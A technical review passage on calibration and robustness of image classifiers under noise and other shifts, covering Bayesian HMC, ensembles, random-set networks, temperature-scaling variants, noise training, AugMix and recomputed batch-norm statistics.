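More accurate Bayesian inference can make predictions less reliable on noisy images. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method that draws sets of weights from something close to the true posterior. The paper compared HMC with ordinary training that penalizes large weights, which finds the single most probable set of weights, and with ensembles of ten networks trained that way.

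Some of MNIST's border pixels are black in every training image. Take a fully connected network, whose first layer has a separate weight for every pixel:

1. During training, the weight on an always-black pixel only ever multiplies zero, so p(D | w) does not depend on it.
2. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior. Training has taught the network nothing about it.
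3. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes the weight to zero, because zero has the lowest penalty. HMC draws it at random from the prior.
4. At test time, noise makes the pixel non-zero. The ordinary network ignores it, while each sampled network multiplies it by a random weight and passes the result on.

The effect adds up over many pixels. Izmailov and colleagues used a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each weight. If 100 always-black pixels receive independent noise with standard deviation s, the input to a first-layer unit changes by a random amount with standard deviation 0.1 × √100 × s = s.

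These random contributions don't cancel when the Bayesian network averages its predictions, because the contributions from each sampled set of weights pass through ReLU layers and the softmax before the averaging and have already altered the class probabilities. Izmailov and colleagues point out that the contributions would cancel in a model that is linear in its weights. They also prove that once an always-black pixel becomes bright enough, the class that a sampled network predicts generally stops depending on the rest of the image.

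The same argument applies to any weighted sum of pixels that is constant throughout the training images, of which an always-black pixel is the simplest example. Convolutional filters are applied to every part of the image, so for them the relevant sums are over small patches. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so it makes all of these sums vary. Shifting a digit, by contrast, leaves its patches almost unchanged.

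Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise to MNIST digits along selected directions. The ordinary and Bayesian networks were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary most, but only the ordinary network kept its accuracy when the noise was along the 50 directions in which they vary least.

The table gives their results for fully connected networks on MNIST. The first column of the original table is headed "CIFAR-10", but their description and the accuracies show that it refers to ordinary MNIST digits.

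| Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Changed scale | Brightness | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.5% | 70.6% | 77.6% | 50.6% | 34.1% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 70.5% | 68.9% | 47.7% |
| HMC | 98.2% | 43.2% | 69.5% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

The noise here had a standard deviation of 3, apparently on pixels that Izmailov and colleagues had already standardised. That is roughly 0.9 on the 0-to-1 scale, nine times the strongest noise in CIFAR-10-C. The 27-point gap between ordinary training and HMC is therefore weak evidence of how large the gap would be in faint noise.

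On CIFAR-10, the same weakness appeared at ordinary noise levels. The HMC networks were more accurate than the ensemble on clean images, but at severity 4 they were less accurate than a single ordinary network on Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise. Their uncertainty estimates degraded less than their accuracy. Averaged over the corruptions, HMC had a better log-likelihood and ECE than the single network, but it was much worse on both than the ensemble under strong corruption.

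These results do not contradict Ovadia and colleagues, because an ensemble averages networks from ordinary training, each of which has near-zero weights on the pixels that were always black. Dropout starts from the same kind of training. Mean-field variational inference is partly protected because it treats every weight as independent, so it cannot reproduce the prior along most combinations of pixels. It can reproduce the prior for a single pixel that is always black, which may be why it scored 8 points lower than ordinary training under noise.

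Bayesian networks performed best on rotated, scaled, sheared and shifted digits. Ovadia and colleagues' MNIST test used only rotations and shifts, so it left out noise, on which Bayesian networks perform worst. It was a good test of rotation but gives little evidence of how variational inference would rank on noisy digits.

Ordinary training also gives this protection only when it includes an explicit penalty on large weights. Izmailov and colleagues note that without this penalty, the weights on always-black pixels stay at their random starting values. The members of a deep ensemble could then respond to background noise in random ways, much like samples from a prior.

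### A prior based on the training images

To fix the problem, Izmailov and colleagues changed the prior on the first layer so that it allows large weights only along directions in which the training images vary. If the inputs have mean zero and Σ is their covariance matrix, the new prior, which they call EmpCov, is:

```
first-layer weights  ~  N(0, αΣ + εI)
variance along principal direction i  =  α × (variance of the data along i) + ε
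```

Here α sets the scale and ε is a small positive constant. In directions where the training images never vary, the prior variance is only ε, so HMC keeps the weights close to zero, as ordinary training would. For convolutional networks, Σ is the covariance of small patches. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

For a convolutional network on MNIST, the new prior raised HMC's accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. On CIFAR-10, HMC with this prior matched the ensemble's log-likelihood and ECE. On images with altered contrast, HMC still did worse than ordinary training.

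The new prior helped little on MNIST digits with added brightness or fog, which raise the average pixel value. If every pixel rises by c, the output of a convolutional filter changes by c times the sum of the filter's weights, so a filter whose weights do not sum to zero responds to the brightening everywhere. Izmailov and colleagues therefore proposed a second prior that keeps these sums small, and it greatly improved the results on both corruptions. Clipped Gaussian noise also brightens MNIST's black background, so it should cause the problems that both priors address.

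HMC is too slow for most practical uses. A single run on these small networks took 1.5 to 3 hours on eight GPUs or a comparable machine. The experiments are more useful as a warning that a broader range of plausible weights does not automatically improve predictions.

### How network design changes the split

Linander and colleagues used ensembles to measure how much of the entropy on noisy images comes from disagreement between members. They trained three designs (a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small Swin transformer) on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, then set 9% of the pixels to white. This is impulse noise, which leaves most pixels untouched, so the figures do not carry over directly to Gaussian noise. The mean individual entropies below come from subtracting disagreement from predictive entropy.

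| Test images | Network | Accuracy | Predictive entropy | Mean individual entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | fully connected | 45% | 1.58 | 1.51 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | convolutional | 75% | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | transformer | 65% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | fully connected | 41% | 1.66 | 1.56 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | convolutional | 20% | 1.92 | 1.53 | 0.39 |
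| CIFAR-10, noisy | transformer | 20% | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| MNIST, noisy | fully connected | 65% | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| MNIST, noisy | convolutional | 73% | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| MNIST, noisy | transformer | 58% | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

The convolutional and transformer ensembles both fell to 20% accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10, but the convolutional ensemble's entropy was 1.92 and the transformer ensemble's was 1.12, out of a possible 2.30. The convolutional ensemble's entropy was also about 1.12 on clean images, 75% of which it classified correctly. An entropy threshold chosen for one design could therefore be useless for another.

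These figures also show that the transformer ensemble was still overconfident after averaging. The entropy of a prediction is at least −ln(confidence), so confidence is at least exp(−entropy). Because exp(−entropy) is a convex function of entropy, a mean entropy of 1.12 implies a mean confidence of at least exp(−1.12), or 33%. Accuracy was only 20%, so mean confidence exceeded it by at least 13 percentage points, and the ECE was at least that large.

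On CIFAR-10, noise raised the convolutional ensemble's entropy mostly by making individual networks spread their probabilities more widely. The individual transformers hardly changed, and nearly all of the increase in their ensemble's entropy came from disagreement between them. On MNIST, disagreement made up more than half of the entropy for the fully connected and transformer ensembles, but less than half for the convolutional one.

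Disagreement alone doesn't reliably indicate accuracy either. On noisy MNIST, the designs with less disagreement were more accurate, but on clean CIFAR-10 the convolutional ensemble had both the most disagreement and the highest accuracy. Linander and colleagues found that predictive entropy and disagreement together identified accurate predictions better than either did alone. The pattern differed between designs and datasets, so users need labelled images to work out what each combination of entropy and disagreement means for their own ensemble.

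### Random-set networks

Ensembles and Bayesian networks need several predictions for every image. *Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) proposes a network that represents uncertainty in a single prediction by giving weight to sets of classes as well as individual classes.

For example, suppose such a network gives a mass of 0.5 to "cat", 0.1 to "truck" and 0.4 to the set "cat or dog". The 0.4 could belong to either animal, so the probability of "cat" is between 0.5 and 0.9. To get ordinary probabilities, the method divides each set's mass equally among its members, which gives 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck". The width of the range for the predicted class, here 0.4, is a separate measure of uncertainty.

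Ten classes can form 1,024 sets, too many to use in practice. Manchingal and colleagues keep the ten single classes and add the 20 sets of classes whose images overlap most in the features of an already trained network. The new network has one output for each of these 30 sets, and training pushes an output towards 1 if its set contains the right class and towards 0 otherwise. Extra penalties discourage negative masses and masses that add up to more than one.

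They compared this method with a five-member ensemble, an ordinary network and several Bayesian methods, all using ResNet-50. The accuracies below are means over five runs on clean images, with standard deviations.

| Method | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MNIST ECE | CIFAR-10 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-set network | 99.71 ± 0.03% | 93.53 ± 0.09% | 0.0029 | 0.0484 |
| Deep ensemble | 99.25 ± 0.01% | 92.73 ± 0.04% | 0.0031 | 0.0482 |
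| Ordinary network | 99.12 ± 0.04% | 92.08 ± 0.42% | 0.0052 | 0.0669 |

The random-set network's lead in accuracy is larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 it beat the ensemble by 0.80 points, with standard deviations below 0.1. The reported variation may be too small, though, because Manchingal and colleagues give the ordinary network's MNIST accuracy as 99.12% in one table and 98.90% in another, a difference of more than five standard deviations.

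The gains in calibration over the ensemble are much less convincing. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's ECE was slightly lower than the random-set network's, although Manchingal and colleagues describe their network as having the lowest. On MNIST, the random-set network's ECE was 0.0002 lower than the ensemble's. With 10,000 test digits, the sampling error in the network's accuracy alone is about 0.0005, so this difference could easily be chance.

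The ensemble may also have been weaker than usual. Manchingal and colleagues' description suggests that they averaged the members' outputs before applying the softmax, whereas a deep ensemble normally averages the probabilities. If one network favours a class by a logit gap of 10 and another opposes it by a gap of 2, averaging the gaps gives a confidence of 98%, but averaging the probabilities gives 56%. The usual procedure could therefore have given the ensemble much lower confidence on images where its members disagreed.

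Random-set networks also gave wider probability ranges for images from new classes. For the CIFAR-10 network, the mean width rose from 0.007 on its own test images to 0.260 on SVHN. For the MNIST network, it rose from 0.001 to only 0.070 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, although every prediction there is wrong.

In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) rotated a handwritten 3 from −90° to 90° and recorded the entropy of a random-set network's predictions. Entropy was low within 30° of upright, the range in which ordinary MNIST networks keep most of their accuracy, and high at larger angles. The experiment used only one digit, however, and probably an easy one, since a 3 on its side looks more like an "m" or a "w" than like any other digit. A 1 would be a harder test because a network can mistake it for a 7 when it lies on its side.

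## Recalibrating a trained classifier

Recalibration takes much less computation than an ensemble or a Bayesian network. It leaves one trained network unchanged and adjusts only its output probabilities, using a rule fitted on held-out images (labelled images that the network did not train on). The simplest rule has one parameter, the temperature.

### Temperature scaling

The usual reference for temperature scaling is *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues. The method has four steps:

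1. Fix the weights of the trained network.
2. Run the network on the held-out images and save the logits.
3. Find the positive number T that gives the lowest average negative log-likelihood when you divide every logit by T.
4. Divide the logits of each new image by the same T before applying the softmax.

For an image with logits 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

| T | First class | Second class | Third class |
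|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predictions and accuracy do not change, but the scaling can lower the classifier's confidence in its wrong predictions.

At the best T, the slope of the average negative log-likelihood is zero, which gives this condition:

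```
mean of z_y  =  mean of Σ_k p_k z_k
```

Here z_y is the original logit of the true class, p_k is the probability of class k after scaling, and both means are over the held-out images. The right side is the average true-class logit you would expect if the probabilities were correct. If the network makes more mistakes than its probabilities imply, the left side is lower than the right. Raising T shifts probability towards classes with lower logits, which reduces the right side until the two match.

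### Why a temperature from clean images is too small

In a made-up example with two classes, the predicted class's logit is always 4 higher than the other on clean images, and the prediction is correct 95% of the time. Confidence equals accuracy when 4/T = ln(0.95/0.05), which gives a temperature of T = 1.36. If noise halves the logit gap to 2 and lowers accuracy to 70%, the same T gives a confidence of 81%, which is 11 points too high. Matching confidence to accuracy on the noisy images requires T = 2/ln(0.70/0.30) = 2.36.

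A single temperature T cannot suit every noise level or rotation angle. For example, the temperature needed at 20° of rotation will generally differ from the one needed at 60°.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on ordinary ResNet-50 networks in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*. The results on corrupted images are averages over 15 corruption types and five severities. ECE is in percentage points from here on in this section, so 22.60 means 0.226.

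| Test images | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 4.16 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 74.6% | 22.60 | 15.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.0% | 17.11 | 2.31 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 51.0% | 38.29 | 14.11 |

Temperature scaling removed 73% of the calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 but only 33% on the corrupted images, much as Ovadia and colleagues found. It helped more on CIFAR-100-C, probably because the CIFAR-100 network was already very overconfident on clean images, which led to a larger temperature (T).

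Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse. For a DenseNet-121 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it raised ECE from 8.26 to 15.01 on clean images and from 25.83 to 36.23 on corrupted ones. Accuracy on the corrupted images was only 24%, and underconfidence alone cannot push ECE above accuracy, so the fitted T was almost certainly below 1, which raises confidence. This could happen if the held-out images were easier than the test images, for example because the network had trained on some of them.

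### Fitting the temperature on different images

One fix is to fit T on images that are harder to classify. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (Tomani, Gruber et al., 2021) does this by applying random changes to the held-out images before fitting. This requires no new labels, but the user has to guess which changes will occur in practice and how strong they will be. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta et al., 2025) notes that the method can work only to the extent that the random changes resemble the real ones.

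Results on camera-trap photographs suggest that fitting the temperature on a harder held-out set helps. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Zhang and colleagues' ordinary network from 14.99 to 3.61, even though the test photographs came from cameras in new locations. In a related experiment, their networks were 60% to 64% accurate on the validation images and 72% to 77% accurate on the test images. If the ordinary network showed the same pattern, its temperature was fitted on images harder than the test images.

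Another method adds images unrelated to the task to the held-out set. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one unlabelled picture for every ten held-out images, taking the pictures from Textures, a collection of photographs of surfaces and patterns. These pictures belong to none of the classes (a semantic shift), so the researchers gave each one an artificial label that divides the probability equally among the classes. They then chose the temperature T that minimized the average loss over both kinds of image.

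The artificial labels raise T. For example, an unrelated picture with logits 4, 1 and 0 has a loss of 2.40 at T = 1 and 1.47 at T = 2. The table shows both repairs applied to the two-class example, assuming that the predicted class leads by 3 on unrelated pictures.

| Images used to fit T | T | Confidence on clean images (95% correct) | Confidence on noisy images (70% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
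| none | 1 | 98% | 88% |
| clean | 1.36 | 95% | 81% |
| clean, plus a tenth as many unrelated | 1.61 | 92% | 78% |
| clean and noisy in equal numbers | 1.67 | 92% | 77% |
| noisy | 2.36 | 84% | 70% |

In this example, a few unrelated pictures have nearly the same effect as many noisy ones, although they contain no information about noise. They help only because they lower confidence everywhere. The classifier therefore becomes underconfident on clean images as it improves on noisy ones, and no choice of images can avoid that while T is the same for every input.

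### A separate temperature for each image

Density-aware calibration, which Tomani, Waseda and colleagues proposed in 2023, sets the temperature T according to how unusual an image is, measured by the distance from its features to the nearest training features at several layers of the network. Ideally, a noisy image gets a high temperature and a clean one keeps a low temperature. The method needs no examples of the shift, but it does require access to the inner layers, a stored set of training features and a search through them for every new image.

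Density-aware calibration depends on errors having unusual features. If the sideways 1 that Soni and colleagues' network misclassified as a 7 has features close to those of real 7s, the method will treat it as a familiar image and leave the confidence high.

Energy-based calibration (Kim and Kwon, 2024) uses only the logits, which it summarizes in one number, the energy −ln Σ exp(z_k). For the logits 4, 1 and 0, the energy is −4.07. The method fits one normal curve to the energies of correctly classified held-out images and another to the energies of misclassified and unrelated images. It then lowers the temperature for images whose energy is typical of the first group and raises it for images whose energy is typical of the second.

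Quantile-adaptive temperature scaling needs no extra images at all. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, compare an image's confidence with the confidences on clean held-out images:

```
q(x) = share of held-out images with confidence no higher than that of x
T(x) = a (1 − q(x)) + b
```

a and b are the positive numbers that minimize negative log-likelihood on the held-out images. Suppose a = 2 and b = 1, and an image has logits 4, 1 and 0, which give a confidence of 0.94 before recalibration. If the classifier's confidence is close to 1 on most clean images, 0.94 might have q = 0.1, which gives T = 2.8 and a final confidence of 0.63. If the classifier is usually less confident, 0.94 might have q = 0.9, which gives T = 1.2 and a final confidence of 0.89.

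Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the method withstands shifts because shifts mostly preserve the order of the confidences. But q compares each image's confidence with those of the clean held-out set, so it depends only on that image's own confidence. The improvement more likely occurs because noise lowers the confidence, which lowers q and raises the temperature. A misclassified image whose confidence matches the highest among clean images still gets the lowest temperature, b.

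They fitted every method on clean CIFAR-100 images and reported each corruption separately. These are the ECE values of a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on the Gaussian noise file of CIFAR-100-C:

| Severity (σ) | No scaling | Temperature scaling | Energy-based | Feature clipping | Quantile-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.04) | 25.36 | 22.50 | 10.51 | 7.08 | 6.09 |
| 2 (0.06) | 39.25 | 34.88 | 20.01 | 12.16 | 11.89 |
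| 3 (0.08) | 48.77 | 43.00 | 26.34 | 16.05 | 15.68 |
| 4 (0.09) | 51.67 | 45.34 | 28.53 | 17.13 | 16.85 |
| 5 (0.10) | 55.53 | 48.71 | 30.62 | 18.68 | 18.74 |

For Gaussian noise at the highest severity, ordinary temperature scaling removed 12% of the calibration error and the quantile-adaptive version removed 66%. The quantile-adaptive version still left a large error of almost 19 points, nearly twice its average of 9.89 over all 15 corruptions at that severity.

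At severity 5, feature clipping had a slightly lower ECE than Chakraborty and colleagues' quantile-adaptive method on all three kinds of noise and on glass blur, although they describe their method as the strongest on every type of corruption. Feature clipping limits the size of the network's features, which can change the classifier's predictions, and it was less accurate than the original classifier in 94% of their comparisons. The quantile-adaptive method leaves every prediction unchanged, which is a good reason to prefer it when the two methods have almost equal ECE.

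The comparison with ordinary temperature scaling may be too favourable. On clean CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered this transformer's ECE by only 13%, from 10.79 to 9.43, whereas it lowered the ECE of the four networks that Zhang and colleagues tested by 77% to 86%. The transformer may be unusually hard to calibrate with a single temperature, or the fitted temperature may have been poor. The papers also disagree about what data energy-based calibration needs. Chakraborty and colleagues say it needs samples from each new kind of shift, but Roschewitz and colleagues say it uses the same unrelated images in every case.

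### Two methods that change the training

Zhang and colleagues' own method, frequency-aware gradient rectification, changes how the network trains. To make the network rely less on fine detail, it removes such detail from 5% of the images in each pass through the training data, much as strong JPEG compression does. It then computes two gradients. The first, g_main, comes from the classification loss on all the images, and the second, g_cal, from a smooth version of ECE on the unfiltered ones. If a step that improves classification would worsen calibration on clean images, the method removes the conflicting part:

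```
if g_main · g_cal < 0:
    g = g_main − (g_main · g_cal / ‖g_cal‖²) g_cal
```

For example, if g_main = (1, 1) and g_cal = (−1, 0), the result is (0, 1), which no longer affects the calibration loss to a first approximation.

Filtering and the gradient correction affect calibration differently. On a ResNet-50, filtering alone gave an ECE of 9.78 on CIFAR-10-C but 11.54 on clean CIFAR-10, where it made the network underconfident. The correction alone gave 18.60 on CIFAR-10-C and 2.24 on clean CIFAR-10. Together they gave 6.78 and 0.65, compared with 15.20 and 1.14 for ordinary training with temperature scaling. Some of the gain comes from the classification loss, dual focal loss, which discourages extreme confidence. Training with that loss alone gave an ECE of 14.02 on CIFAR-10-C.

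A faster version, which is close to recalibration, starts from an ordinary trained network and retrains only the last layer. This took 0.29 hours, compared with 1.62 hours for the original training. ECE was 7.07 on CIFAR-10-C and 9.94 on CIFAR-100-C. Retraining can change predictions, but accuracy on both corrupted sets stayed within a point of the ordinary network's. None of the ECE or accuracy figures is for Gaussian noise alone.

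Early uncertainty anchoring also changes the training. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, noticed that calibration is often best well before training ends. Their ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 had its lowest ECE around epoch 60 of 200, and later training raised accuracy a little while making the network more overconfident. They therefore save a copy of the early network and penalize the final one for moving too far from it:

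```
loss = −ln p_y + α KL(p_early ‖ p) + β KL(q ‖ p)
```

Here p is the current prediction and p_early is the saved network's prediction for the same image. The distribution q comes from how closely the image's early features match the average features of each class. For a single training image, the loss is lowest when

```
p = (y + α p_early + β q) / (1 + α + β)
```

where y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The method therefore gives each image its own softened label. If α = β = 0.2 and both early distributions give the true class 0.6, the target is 0.89. If both give it 0.99, the target is 0.997. Ordinary training pushes both images towards 1.

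On clean images, this reduced the ResNet-50's ECE from 3.36 to 0.54 on CIFAR-10 and from 9.19 to 1.28 on CIFAR-100, with slightly higher accuracy on both. Anchoring to a later, more accurate network gave a higher CIFAR-10 ECE of 2.14. For CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, Xie and colleagues plot ECE against shift level and describe their method's ECE as lower than that of most other methods at every level. They don't give a separate result for Gaussian noise on these datasets, and they compare the method with other training methods rather than with temperature scaling. This is therefore weak evidence that the method beats simple recalibration on noisy images.

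### Natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues tested whether calibration methods also work when images change for ordinary reasons. They trained 420 networks for eight tasks, 240 from scratch and 180 starting from large pretrained models. Two tasks, Living-17 and Entity-30, used unfamiliar subtypes of known classes. Four were medical, with changes such as new scanners, hospitals or tissue stains. Of the other two, one switched to a different set of camera traps and the other switched from photographs to drawings and clip art. Some of these tasks also changed how common each class was, so their shifts are not purely covariate shifts.

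For single networks, adding the unrelated Textures pictures to the calibration set gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even those with X-rays and mammograms, which look nothing like the added pictures. But on five tasks, better calibration on shifted images tended to come with worse calibration on familiar ones, as in the two-class example.

The best temperature depends on how often the classifier will receive shifted images. A higher temperature may help if many images are noisy, even if it makes the classifier underconfident on clean ones, but an ordinary temperature may work better if most images are clean.

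Adding unrelated pictures often made ensembles worse on shifted and familiar images, probably because averaging already lowers confidence when members disagree, so a higher temperature lowers it too far. Ordinary temperature scaling still helped. Scaling each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while scaling the averaged prediction was better on familiar images for five tasks. Ensembles of pretrained networks, with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each member, gave the best results overall.

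These results cast doubt on some conclusions from artificial corruptions. Kim and Kwon had reported that combining energy-based and density-aware calibration gave the best calibration on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. On the natural shifts, density-aware calibration helped considerably with mammograms, made some methods worse on tissue images and had little effect on three other tasks. Energy-based calibration did well, but plain temperature scaling did at least as well when given the same unrelated pictures. The earlier tests gave unrelated pictures only to the energy-based method, so the temperature scaling result may reflect unequal comparisons more than the use of artificial corruptions.

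Zhang and colleagues found a clearer reversal with AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image. It lowered a DenseNet-121's ECE on CIFAR-10-C from 23.51 to 11.03, but raised ECE on three datasets with natural shifts, from 12.23 to 16.99 for tissue images, from 14.99 to 22.18 for camera traps and from 41.94 to 48.68 for satellite photographs. Accuracy also fell sharply on all three, so the training itself may have gone badly there.

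A method that calibrates well on CIFAR-10-C may therefore fail on a new scanner or camera. Good results on the eight natural-shift tasks may also not carry over to CIFAR-10-C, because none of those tasks isolates Gaussian noise or rotation. For Gaussian noise, the separate results on CIFAR-100-C are more direct evidence than any average over natural shifts. Neither CIFAR-C nor the natural shifts can show which recalibration method works best for large rotations.

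## Training methods and network designs that reduce the loss

Recalibration changes a network's confidence in its wrong predictions but doesn't correct them. Classifying a larger share of noisy or rotated images correctly requires changing the training images, the network's design, or the way it processes a test image.

### Training on noisy copies

The simplest remedy for noise is to add it during training. Each time the training program uses an image, it draws fresh noise and keeps the original label:

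```
minimize the average of   loss( f(clip(x + σε)), y )
```

Because the noise is new every time, the network can't memorize particular noisy copies. It has to learn to label most of the points around each training image correctly, which pushes nearby decision boundaries away from the image.

Ford and colleagues trained two Wide ResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise. For each image, they drew the noise's standard deviation σ at random, between 0 and 0.1 for one network and between 0 and 0.4 for the other. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities except in the last two rows. The first row leaves out Gaussian noise because two of the networks had trained on it.

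| Test images | Clean training | Noise, σ up to 0.1 | Noise, σ up to 0.4 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types except Gaussian noise | 76.3% | 81.2% | 74.7% | 80.9% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 91.8% | 84.6% | 82.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 81.5% | 84.5% | 68.8% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 90.0% | 82.9% | 85.4% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 58.9% | 41.5% | 77.0% |
| Contrast, severity 5 | 85.7% | 19.4% | 18.0% | 55.3% |
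| Fog, severity 5 | 76.6% | 38.0% | 24.0% | 44.2% |

The 5-point gain in the first row combines individual gains and losses of more than 30 points. Training with mild noise nearly eliminated the accuracy loss from shot noise and reduced the loss from JPEG compression, but it left the network only 9 points above guessing on images with the most severe contrast corruption.

A likely reason is that noise training teaches a network to ignore faint detail, which in noisy images is mostly noise. Lowering the contrast makes all detail faint, including the parts that identify the object. Fog also lowers contrast, and it adds a smooth haze. Yin and colleagues found that a noise-trained network makes more errors than an ordinary one on very low-frequency disturbances.

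The network trained with noise of σ up to 0.4 did worse overall than the one trained on clean images. In the table, it beat the network trained with milder noise only on impulse noise.

Even at the noise level used in training, a network can still misclassify some noisy copies of many images. Ford and colleagues tested a network at σ = 0.1, the level it was trained on, and found that for about 40% of test images it misclassified at least 1 in 1,000 noisy copies. The errors are therefore not confined to a small group of hard images.

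Training with Gaussian noise can have little effect on accuracy for clean images. On ImageNet, training at σ = 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 75.9% to 75.5%, and training at σ = 0.4 lowered it to 74.2%. The network trained at σ = 0.4 correctly classified 65.2% of images with noise of that strength.

### How much noise to use

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* argues that earlier work got mixed results from training with noise partly because it did not tune σ. Unlike Ford and colleagues' method, its method starts from a trained network rather than a new one, adds noise to only half of each batch so that the network still trains on clean images, and chooses σ by experiment from nine candidate values. A single fixed σ worked better than a mixture.

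With that tuning, training a ResNet-50 with Gaussian or speckle noise alone beat almost all earlier defences on ImageNet-C. In a well-known experiment, networks trained on one set of distortions gained nothing on others, and the paper suggests this was because the experiment used far stronger noise.

The same paper also trains a second network, the generator, to turn random numbers into noise that raises the classifier's loss as much as possible, while the classifier trains to withstand it. The generator handles each pixel separately, so it can change the distribution of noise values but cannot create spatial patterns. The total length of the noise is fixed so that the generator cannot raise the loss by adding more. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from earlier versions so that the classifier stays robust to them. The paper reports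 a further gain over tuned Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C and MNIST-C, including on corruptions other than noise.

### AugMix

Training on Gaussian noise and then testing on Gaussian noise says little about corruptions that nobody anticipated. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, therefore left noise and blur out of training altogether. Their method varies each image with other operations, such as rotations, shifts and reductions in the number of grey levels:

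1. Build three altered copies, each with a random chain of one to three operations.
2. Average the three copies pixel by pixel, with random weights.
3. Average the result with the original image, again with a random weight.
4. Do all this twice, which gives two mixed versions of the original.

A long chain of operations can wreck an image. Mixing several short chains with the original gives variety while keeping the object recognizable.

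The second half of the method is an extra term in the loss:

```
loss = −ln p_y(original) + λ JS(p_original, p_mix1, p_mix2)
```

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is the same quantity as the disagreement within an ensemble, but measured across three versions of one image instead of three networks. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the first a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.6 on one mix and 0.3 on the other. The average is 0.6 and the divergence is 0.14. The divergence is zero only when all three predictions are identical.

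Hendrycks and colleagues trained four network designs and averaged their error over the 15 main corruption types:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (flips and crops) | 29.0% | 55.6% |
| Adversarial training | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| Mixup (averages pairs of different images) | 23.5% | 52.6% |
| AugMix | 12.5% | 38.3% |

The reported improvement from AugMix covers every corruption type at every severity, including Gaussian noise, which the networks never saw in training. Noise training did not produce such a broad improvement. AugMix also gave the most stable predictions on CIFAR-10-P, but this is weaker evidence because AugMix trains on small rotations and a stable prediction can still be wrong.

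### Recomputing the batch statistics

Some of the damage from noise can be undone without any retraining. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each feature h:

```
h′ = γ (h − μ) / √(v + small constant) + β
```

During training, μ and v are the feature's mean and variance over the current batch of images, while γ and β are learned. The network also keeps running averages of μ and v, which describe clean images, and uses them at test time.

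Unclipped Gaussian noise in the pixel values adds σ²‖w‖² to the variance of the response of a filter with weights w. For the 3×3 vertical-stroke filter with rows of −1, 2, −1, ‖w‖² is 18, so noise with σ = 0.1 adds an error with standard deviation 0.42 to the response. This error doesn't change the mean response until the ReLU, which removes the negative values and keeps the positive ones. For a normal variable centred on zero, the mean after a ReLU is 0.40 times the standard deviation, so doubling the standard deviation doubles the mean that reaches the next layer.

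In 2020, Nado and colleagues and Schneider and colleagues separately proposed replacing the stored μ and v with values computed from the test images. This requires no labels or changes to the weights, and both papers reported much better accuracy on artificially corrupted images. It should also help on MNIST, where clipped noise brightens the black background, which shifts feature means in the same direction on every image.

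Recomputing v corrects the scale of the features without removing the noise. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 on clean images and 2 on noisy ones. Recomputing v brings the standard deviation back to 1, but the part that comes from the object now has a standard deviation of only 0.5. This can raise or lower confidence. Where noise has inflated the features, recomputing v shrinks them and probably narrows the logit gaps. Where the signal has faded in later layers, as Kang and colleagues observed, recomputing v amplifies both the remaining signal and the noise.

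The method also depends on the other images in the batch. Imagine a feature that equals 3 on cats and 0 on everything else. In a batch with ten equally common classes its mean is 0.3, and cats stand out. In a batch of nothing but cats its mean is 3, so subtracting the mean gives every image a zero and the feature no longer marks cats. Small batches cause a similar problem, because the estimates are poor. A common compromise blends the stored mean with the new one from n test images:

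```
μ = (N μ_stored + n μ_test) / (N + n)
```

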